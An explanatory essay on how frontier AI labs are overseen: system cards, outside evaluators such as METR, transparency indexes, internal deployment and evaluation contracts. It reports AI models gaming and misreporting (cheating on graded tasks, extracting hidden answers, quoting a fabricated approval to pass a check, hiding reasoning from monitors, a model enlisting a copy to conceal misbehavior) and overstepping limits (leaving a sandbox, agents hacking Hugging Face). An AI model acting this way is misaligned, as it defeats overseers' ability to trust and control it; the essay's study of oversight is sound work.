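# Outside oversight, cooperation between developers, and safety norms in private AI labs

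## What is a private AI lab, and what counts as oversight?

A private AI lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models and sells access to them. "Private" means that investors rather than a government own it, so the term includes companies listed on a stock exchange. The labs that matter most for safety build frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. As the best models improve, a company that doesn't improve its own can stop being a frontier lab.

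In late 2026 the leading developers are three American companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes GPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies compete with them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87 of the notable models of 2025 and universities produced one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models by hand, and "notable" is a broader category than "frontier", so the counts are better evidence of a pattern than of exact shares.

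The pattern is fairly new. According to an essay in Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, academic institutions released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 companies released all but three of the several dozen significant ones. The essay attributes the change to AI research needing more data, money and computing power than universities have. In 2021 the US government put $1.5 billion into academic AI research outside defense, and Google spent that much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. This funding drew researchers into industry. The share of new AI PhDs who took industry jobs rose from about a fifth to around 70% over the two decades to the early 2020s. OpenAI changed for similar reasons. It started as a non-profit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure a little over three years later so that it could spend more on computing power and staff.

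Companies have trade secrets to protect, so they tend to publish less than academic researchers, who usually share enough for others to repeat their work. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models, so outsiders who want these details have to ask for them.

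### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, is a good example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes at length how the company made it. A system card is the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model, explaining how it tested the model and what it found.

In training, the first stage, the model learns general patterns from a vast body of text, and the developer then shapes it into a useful assistant, partly by rewarding success on practice tasks. Anthropic describes the sources of its data in one sentence, as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. An outsider at this stage could examine the data, the practice tasks or early snapshots of the model. Some of Anthropic's practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it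 a password, which in effect rewarded it for guessing one. When Anthropic's staff then checked all the tasks in which a model operates a computer, they judged that about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. They removed those tasks from future training runs and published the finding, which outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of learning.

Testing overlaps with training, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It also gave METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, ten business days of access to the model through a programming interface, with the model's written reasoning visible. Much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several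 weeks. It said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Even on those terms, outside testers were useful. Another partner ran thousands of trials and noticed one in which the model had used a compiler to read files outside its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. Anthropic rated the incident as minor, which seems fair. More importantly, it admitted that external evaluators, not its own alignment tests, had caught both this incident and the more serious ones it had disclosed earlier, which occurred in cybersecurity tests.

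Anthropic's employees were already using the model heavily for research and engineering before its public release, a practice called internal deployment. The company's monitoring found that the model worked around a restriction to finish its task in fewer than 0.01% of cases. In one case, it got past a check on deleting a computing job by quoting an approval that the user had never written. Some models are only ever deployed internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that appeared to be more powerful than the best released Claude model of the time. Anthropic used it "heavily" for coding and for generating data, and had no plans to release it. A rule that takes effect at release would not cover such a model, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal deployment as well.

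The decision to release the model was also Anthropic's. It released one version, Fable 5.1, to everyone and another, Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, to organizations it had vetted. In April it had withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general access, citing the jump in capabilities. Anyone can probe the public version of a model after release, but by then, as Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, testers have missed the period when the developer could still change the safeguards before launch.

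The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models. In 2025 it received Claude models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and Anthropic changed its defenses in response to what the testers found. But the institute did not get Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. Later in September there were reports that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the institute was testing the newest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It was also one of three outside organizations that examined Mythos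 5.2 before its November release, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. The institute's access depends on voluntary agreements, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Kinds of oversight

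Oversight can range from reading a company's report to forbidding it to sell a product. It helps to sort the kinds by who acts and what they can do about the problems they find.

| Kind | Who acts | What they work from | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | The developer publishes and anyone may read | Whatever the developer chooses to print | Criticize, or take their business elsewhere |
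| Third-party evaluation | Outside testers, on agreed terms | The model, usually for a limited time | Tell the developer, and publish if the terms allow |
| Audit | Independent reviewers | Confidential records and staff interviews as well as models | Confirm or dispute the company's claims |
| Government supervision | Public authorities | What law or agreement entitles them to see | Restrict or punish, where they have legal power |
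| Internal checks | The board, safety teams, employees | Potentially almost everything | Delay a release, object, or speak up outside |

Public disclosure reaches the most people but lets them check very little for themselves. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol, another OpenAI model. Readers cannot rerun the simulation, but they can study the documents that developers publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with OpenAI's and Google's and assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, without testing any model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 section by section and disputes Anthropic's position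 on the risks of automated research. Both analyses depend on what the developers chose to disclose. In one public risk report, Anthropic redacted passages that might help someone misuse a model and others that were commercially sensitive, but gave the full text to an internal review team.

Third-party evaluation and audit are easy to confuse because the same organization may do both. An evaluator tests what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether what the company says about its models and its own conduct is true. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* comes close to an audit. It examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR found that most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative, and that the company was relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees, which testing the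 model could not have revealed. Brundage and colleagues say that full auditing, with deep and secure access to non-public information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. But they count METR's review of Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage risk among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

Governments play two different roles. A company can refuse testing by the British institute, but Anthropic could not refuse the temporary export restrictions that the US government imposed on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. ITPro describes those restrictions as essentially a ban on foreign users.

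Employees see the most of a company's work but are its least independent reviewers. Brundage and colleagues describe commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. They conclude from aviation that safety reporting works only if the people who report are structurally independent and safe from retaliation. Anthropic has tried combining inside and outside review by having its own stress-testing team review the sabotage report alongside METR. For Mythos 5.1, it also had an older Claude model compare a draft of the system card's alignment section with internal staff discussions. The model's review described the draft as accurate but listed some omissions, including detail on two observations similar to the sandbox incident. Anthropic replied that it needed outside partners' approval to describe those two, which shows that confidentiality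 can restrict what developers disclose as well as what testers disclose.

### Norms, commitments, frameworks and laws

Overseers need a standard to judge developers' conduct against. The loosest kind is a safety norm, a shared expectation about how developers should act, whether or not any law requires it. For example, developers are expected to publish a system card with a major model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do this, and people would comment if one of them didn't.

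A voluntary commitment is more definite. It is a public promise that no law requires a developer to make or keep. The agreements to let the British institute test models before deployment are examples. The events of September show both the value and the limits of such promises.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to the precautions it will take. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A higher one, CB-2, covers models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, so its precautions include real-time filters and protections against theft of the model. It judged that the model falls short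 of CB-2. Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and made the judgment itself, as developers usually do under these frameworks.

A public authority can enforce a law but not a norm. One such law is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework to meet its obligations under that act and European rules. But the boundary between norms and law is not fixed. Brundage and colleagues call early norms on access, evaluation and disclosure a form of "soft law" because they influence what formal rules can realistically require later.

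### The claim and the doubts about it

The case for stronger norms depends on three claims: outside scrutiny of frontier developers is thin, their cooperation on safety is fragmented, and shared norms would reduce the resulting risk. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

The survey of practice by Brundage and colleagues, which covers the period up to December 2025, found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and that assessments were one-off snapshots. The main doubt is whether more access would solve the problem. Anthropic's own staff can see everything, yet Axios quotes them as "less confident" in their assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because their most concrete tests no longer register improvements. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security,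 and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. An outsider with full access would face the same problems. They are a good argument for developing better tests, but a weaker one against letting outsiders check how a company reached its conclusions, as METR did with the survey of 16 employees.

Cooperation is fragmented in that developers mostly negotiate with each outside tester separately, under confidential contracts. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has issued initial best practices. It is unclear whether a more unified system would be better. Brundage and colleagues want many private auditors under public supervision, in part so that no one institution controls oversight of AI. Separate arrangements leave gaps, but a single body's mistakes would affect every developer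 it oversaw.

The claim that norms would reduce risk is the hardest to defend, because it depends on what companies do when a norm becomes expensive to follow. The essay in Just Security argues that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and that industry self-restraint will not preserve prohibitions on the most dangerous uses. Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful about norms, but they warn that if only some developers submit to the audits they propose, the responsible ones will bear the cost while the public stays exposed to the rest. A norm that only careful companies follow could leave the least careful one as dangerous as before and give it a small cost advantage.

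## How much can outsiders see?

Outsiders can tell which developers follow a norm only if they can see what those developers do, and they see mostly what the companies choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most careful measure of this disclosure. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT use it to score companies on how much they reveal about their main models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, so the term covers frontier models and many weaker ones. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could earn a perfect score by describing reckless practices in full.

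### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what goes into building a model, such as training data, computing power and cost. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and the company's tests. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

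The researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report covering every indicator, and seven did. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. For six important companies that sent nothing, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI, the researchers searched public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each indicator independently. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the other 138 cases by discussion.

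Each company could then contest its scores or add information, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average. So a score partly reflects how much effort a company puts into the exercise. A company can also earn some points without revealing the fact in question, for example by saying that its cloud provider holds the energy figures and naming the provider.

The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-model company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored between 26 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big American companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little to gain from a high one.

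Companies revealed least about the basic properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use the model, 26% for computing power, 29% for the model's impact and 31% for how they acquired their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for ingredients. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released models for anyone to download but averaged only 30 overall, so releasing a model this way doesn't guarantee openness about the rest.

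The companies disclosed more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three companies published evidence on whether their safeguards work. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

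IBM earned every point for ingredients, which shows that a developer can disclose them. But IBM's example is weak evidence of what a frontier developer would be willing to reveal. IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, and companies that spend far more have more to lose by explaining what they did. Wan and colleagues found that the makers of the models thought to have used the most computing power revealed the least about that computing power.

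### Is secrecy growing?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced these results. The drop from 58 to 41 is weaker evidence of a decline in transparency than it looks, because the researchers rewrote the test. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, and only nine stayed the same. The researchers also made the scoring stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing a language model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

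The set of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5 points. Without them, the average would have been about 49. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. In 2024, these reports led companies to publish new information on about 17 indicators each.

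Still, a harder test can't explain all the score changes. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, both scored higher on it. Google lost six points and Amazon two, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral, a French developer, lost 37. Mistral had stopped submitting a report, which may account for some of its fall. Meta did submit one, so its fall is the best evidence in the scores that a company became more secretive, unless the new questions suited it badly.

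Direct cases of a company withdrawing information are more convincing, but there are few. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A year later it did not disclose either figure or its carbon emissions, though it had one of the three highest scores. Only about half the companies described the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions.

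Disclosure has grown in other areas. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, some because the researchers had asked.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and it covers models current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Frontier developers have since published a lot about risk. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither index can show whether a longer report is more accurate.

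### Grades for safety practice

The second index assesses what companies do as well as what they disclose. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping very advanced AI from causing a catastrophe), governance, and information sharing. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public documents and a survey it sent to the companies. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators and gave every company a letter grade in each area. The institute averaged these grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

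| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | No |

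The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest grades. Perhaps companies that take more care are more willing to answer questions. But answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and answering is one of the ten information-sharing indicators.

The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it is not a neutral judge. Another of its information-sharing indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organized against building superintelligence. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. Readers who think an AI catastrophe is a remote prospect can reasonably set aside the existential safety grades, where no company got above a D+. The risk assessment grades depend less on assumptions about catastrophe, and the institute publishes the evidence behind them.

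Anthropic comes first in this index but only in the middle of the Stanford one, mainly because the two measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave credit for publishing the instructions and behavior guidelines that shape a model, and for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic does well on similar questions in the Transparency Index, with full marks for its policies on model behavior and acceptable use. Most of the points it misses there are for data and computing power. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but very little about what went into making it.

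### Models that stay inside the company

Both indexes mostly concern products that outsiders can use. The Transparency Index scores one released model per company. The Future of Life Institute included three questions on internal deployment in its survey, but four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before wide use inside the company instead of afterwards. It gave Google DeepMind credit for extending its safety framework to internal deployment.

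Models can harm outsiders before their public release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes how, during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. METR had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that, for this reason, testing a model just before release is not enough.

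METR also produced the best evidence so far on the gap between internal and public models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys, and interviews with about 15 staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the unreleased models included three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October.

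METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It relied partly on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. On that index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the two figures differ because METR included newer, unreleased models.

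The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The internal models matter more for the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise the old rate of progress. With the internal models included, the acceleration continues after Mythos.

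Even with this access, METR couldn't settle every question. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the capability index might exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

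Readers of the published report know much less than METR does. METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could still say how much access it had received and whether a finding depended on redacted material, but the public has to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

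The same gap appeared with Anthropic's February risk report. METR noted that the public could read only a summary of the staff survey behind it. In May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. One of its objections was to how the survey framed its questions, which is hard to judge from a summary of the answers.

As of August, the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models seemed fairly small. Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the two were only 1.5 points apart on the company's index, which is about a month of progress. He suspects the true gap was larger, because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and may not have given it the general skills the index measures. When Anthropic disclosed Model 2, it told Axios that training exploratory models it doesn't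 intend to release is a standard part of its research.

By November, reports described a much wider gap. On November 24 Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones and that researchers could not reliably control them in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

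These claims come from anonymous sources, and outsiders can't examine the tests. The two companies together employ thousands of people, and the most worried may be the most willing to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common such doubts are. The claim about capability has better support. Axios also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model that produced it, though they can't tell from the proof whether Anthropic can control the model.

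In response to Axios, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. If that is right, outsiders have more reason to want information about a model when a company decides not to release it, because they can't test it themselves.

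### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have several reasons to withhold information. Some justify keeping a fact from the public but not from a reviewer who has promised confidentiality.

Trade secrets are the most common example. If Anthropic published the methods behind its faster progress, OpenAI and Google could copy them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one reason for the redactions in METR's report. His other reason was that the details could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster" and so increase the risks that worried METR, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

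The second reason is serious, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacting it explains, because secrecy served both safety and profit here. Neither reason rules out confidential review, since Anthropic had already shown METR the evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the full report without exposing it to rivals, provided they kept it confidential.

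The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep some safety evidence from the public. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone else do the same. The Transparency Index makes no allowance for this. It awards the point for a reproducible risk evaluation only if the company publishes the code and prompts, and only IBM earned it. A frontier developer that sensibly withholds the prompts for its weapons tests loses the point. However, government specialists need those details to judge whether the tests were any good, so the risk of misuse doesn't justify withholding them from everyone.

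The risk of theft can also justify keeping a secret from most reviewers, because each additional person or organization with a copy of a sensitive file gives a thief another target. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic kept a small amount of relevant information from METR during the autumn study because it considered the material too sensitive. For most material, though, a company can reduce the risk by having reviewers read it on its premises.

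The risk of theft is also a poor reason for companies to say nothing about their security. Wan and colleagues argue that companies can describe their protections in outline with little or no harm to security. Anthropic and Google seem to agree. They have cited security as a reason for withholding other information, but both described their protections against model theft well enough to earn the point.

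Unlike the other reasons for secrecy, legal exposure gives a company a motive to hide facts from everyone. Copyright owners have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. If a company publishes what it knows about a model's risks, that may also help people harmed by the model sue the company. A confidentiality agreement offers limited protection, since a court can order a reviewer to hand over documents. But legal exposure is the weakest justification for secrecy. If a company trained its model on books unlawfully, the authors have a strong claim to know. It is more reasonable to worry that employees will stop writing risks down if every record might end up in court, but that justifies giving safety reports some legal protection rather than leaving regulators uninformed.

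None of these reasons applies to certain basic facts: whether a company is using a more capable model internally, roughly how capable it is, what staff use it for, and what rules apply to it. In 2025, METR accepted that labs need not share everything, because transparency sometimes weakens security. But it asked them to publish their policies for scaling up models, disclosing dangerous capabilities and limiting the risks of internal use. It also asked for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that the public would hear if a lab broke its own policies. Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 shows that a company can reveal the basic facts safely. Rivals learned that they were further behind than the public models suggested, but they learned nothing that would help them build a similar model.

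## Who checks the companies' safety work now?

A few organizations test frontier models before or soon after release, and they see things the public doesn't. Some are private and two belong to governments. All of them normally need the developer's cooperation to examine a model that isn't public yet.

METR is the best-documented outside evaluator. It is funded by donations and takes no fees from developers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage, which supports its research as well as its evaluations, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. It could probably survive a dispute with one developer, but it still depends on developers for access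 to unreleased models.

METR lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of which it produced in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and test. Google and Meta did join a month-long pilot in early 2026, in which they, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

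Apollo Research, a private evaluator, specializes in testing whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests by Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute also tested the model's monitorability, or how well people can catch misbehavior by reading its written reasoning.

The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Brundage and colleagues cite the two governments' tests of unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models as examples of deeper access than usual. But they doubt that public agencies can do most of the work, because governments struggle to match private salaries and to keep up with new models.

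### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a good example because METR published the terms along with the results (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access through a programming interface to the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. It also received updated answers to a questionnaire from the earlier pilot. METR doesn't say how long it had access. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often have only days.

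METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The attempt largely failed because METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

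The result depends on how METR counts those attempts. Counting them as failures gives a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The top of that range is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this central finding of its outside evaluation partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

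OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal misbehavior. METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI had caught and reported fairly clumsy misconduct, it would probably have found and reported worse tendencies too. METR added that a future model with a cleaner record might be better at hiding misbehavior, and that a test before release can't settle the question.

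Later news weakened this reassurance. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been hacking through other systems unnoticed for two months before that. If so, OpenAI's monitoring was missing a serious incident at about the time METR cited that monitoring as a good sign. METR could hardly have known, since it was judging the incidents that OpenAI had found.

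OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. The two sides informally understood that this review was only to check for confidential information, and METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR defended the arrangement as a useful prototype but warned readers not to treat it as "robust formal oversight".

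METR doesn't describe having any power to delay the launch either. If it had concluded that Sol was dangerous, it could have told OpenAI. OpenAI would then have decided whether to release the model, and whether to let the public read any of METR's reasons that drew on confidential material.

### What the contracts leave to the developer

Sol's terms were better than most. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers negotiate a confidential contract with each evaluator that settles the scope of the work, the access and the right to publish. Some of their evidence for this is their own experience, and several of them work at METR or Apollo, which would gain from better terms. But outsiders know so little about these contracts that evaluators' staff are among the few people who can describe them.

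Developers influence the timing of tests because they set the launch date. They may also update the model during a test, which can invalidate earlier results. Tight query limits slow the work further. A tester with five days will probably run the tests it already has instead of designing new ones for a new kind of model. By comparison, certifying an aircraft takes months.

Developers influence the scope of an evaluation by choosing how much access to give. Most evaluators get "black-box" access, the same access an ordinary user has. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of how the model reached its answer, such as its chain of thought, and "white-box" access adds the model's internal workings. Brundage and colleagues describe gray-box and white-box access as highly limited. Companies also often refuse to guarantee that they won't train on the evaluator's questions, and such training could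 spoil the test for later models.

Some companies don't name their outside testers. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessment without saying who carried it out, so outsiders can't ask the testers whether the company's summary is fair.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was limited by its scope. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety research group. They give the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Both ranges leave out most of the two months. OpenAI's own technical report touched on the whole period, but in less depth.

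The access was still worth having. In 91 pages, the three investigators gave the fullest public account of how the agents planned the attack on a secret message board and tried to hide it. They reported that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they flagged. However, they used AI models to help analyze the agents' behavior, and these models often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous". Longer access would have left more time for people to check that analysis.

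Anthropic has given METR different terms for almost every piece of work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had only the narrower right to redact non-public information, yet it redacted that report heavily, probably because METR had seen far more worth hiding. A company's formal rights are therefore a poor guide to how much readers will see.

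In October Anthropic went further, giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on September 12 to follow Anthropic in widening evaluators' access.

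| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | Time | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | The model, its reasoning, a questionnaire | Undisclosed | Approval of the post |
| Hugging Face incident (August) | Internal records at OpenAI | Six days | Redaction |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (October) | The internal report | Undisclosed | Veto and redaction |
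| Research speed at Anthropic (November) | Internal data, staff interviews | About 11 weeks | Redaction of non-public information |
| Staff inside Anthropic (from October) | Nearly what the company's risk team sees | Ongoing | No veto over risk analysis |

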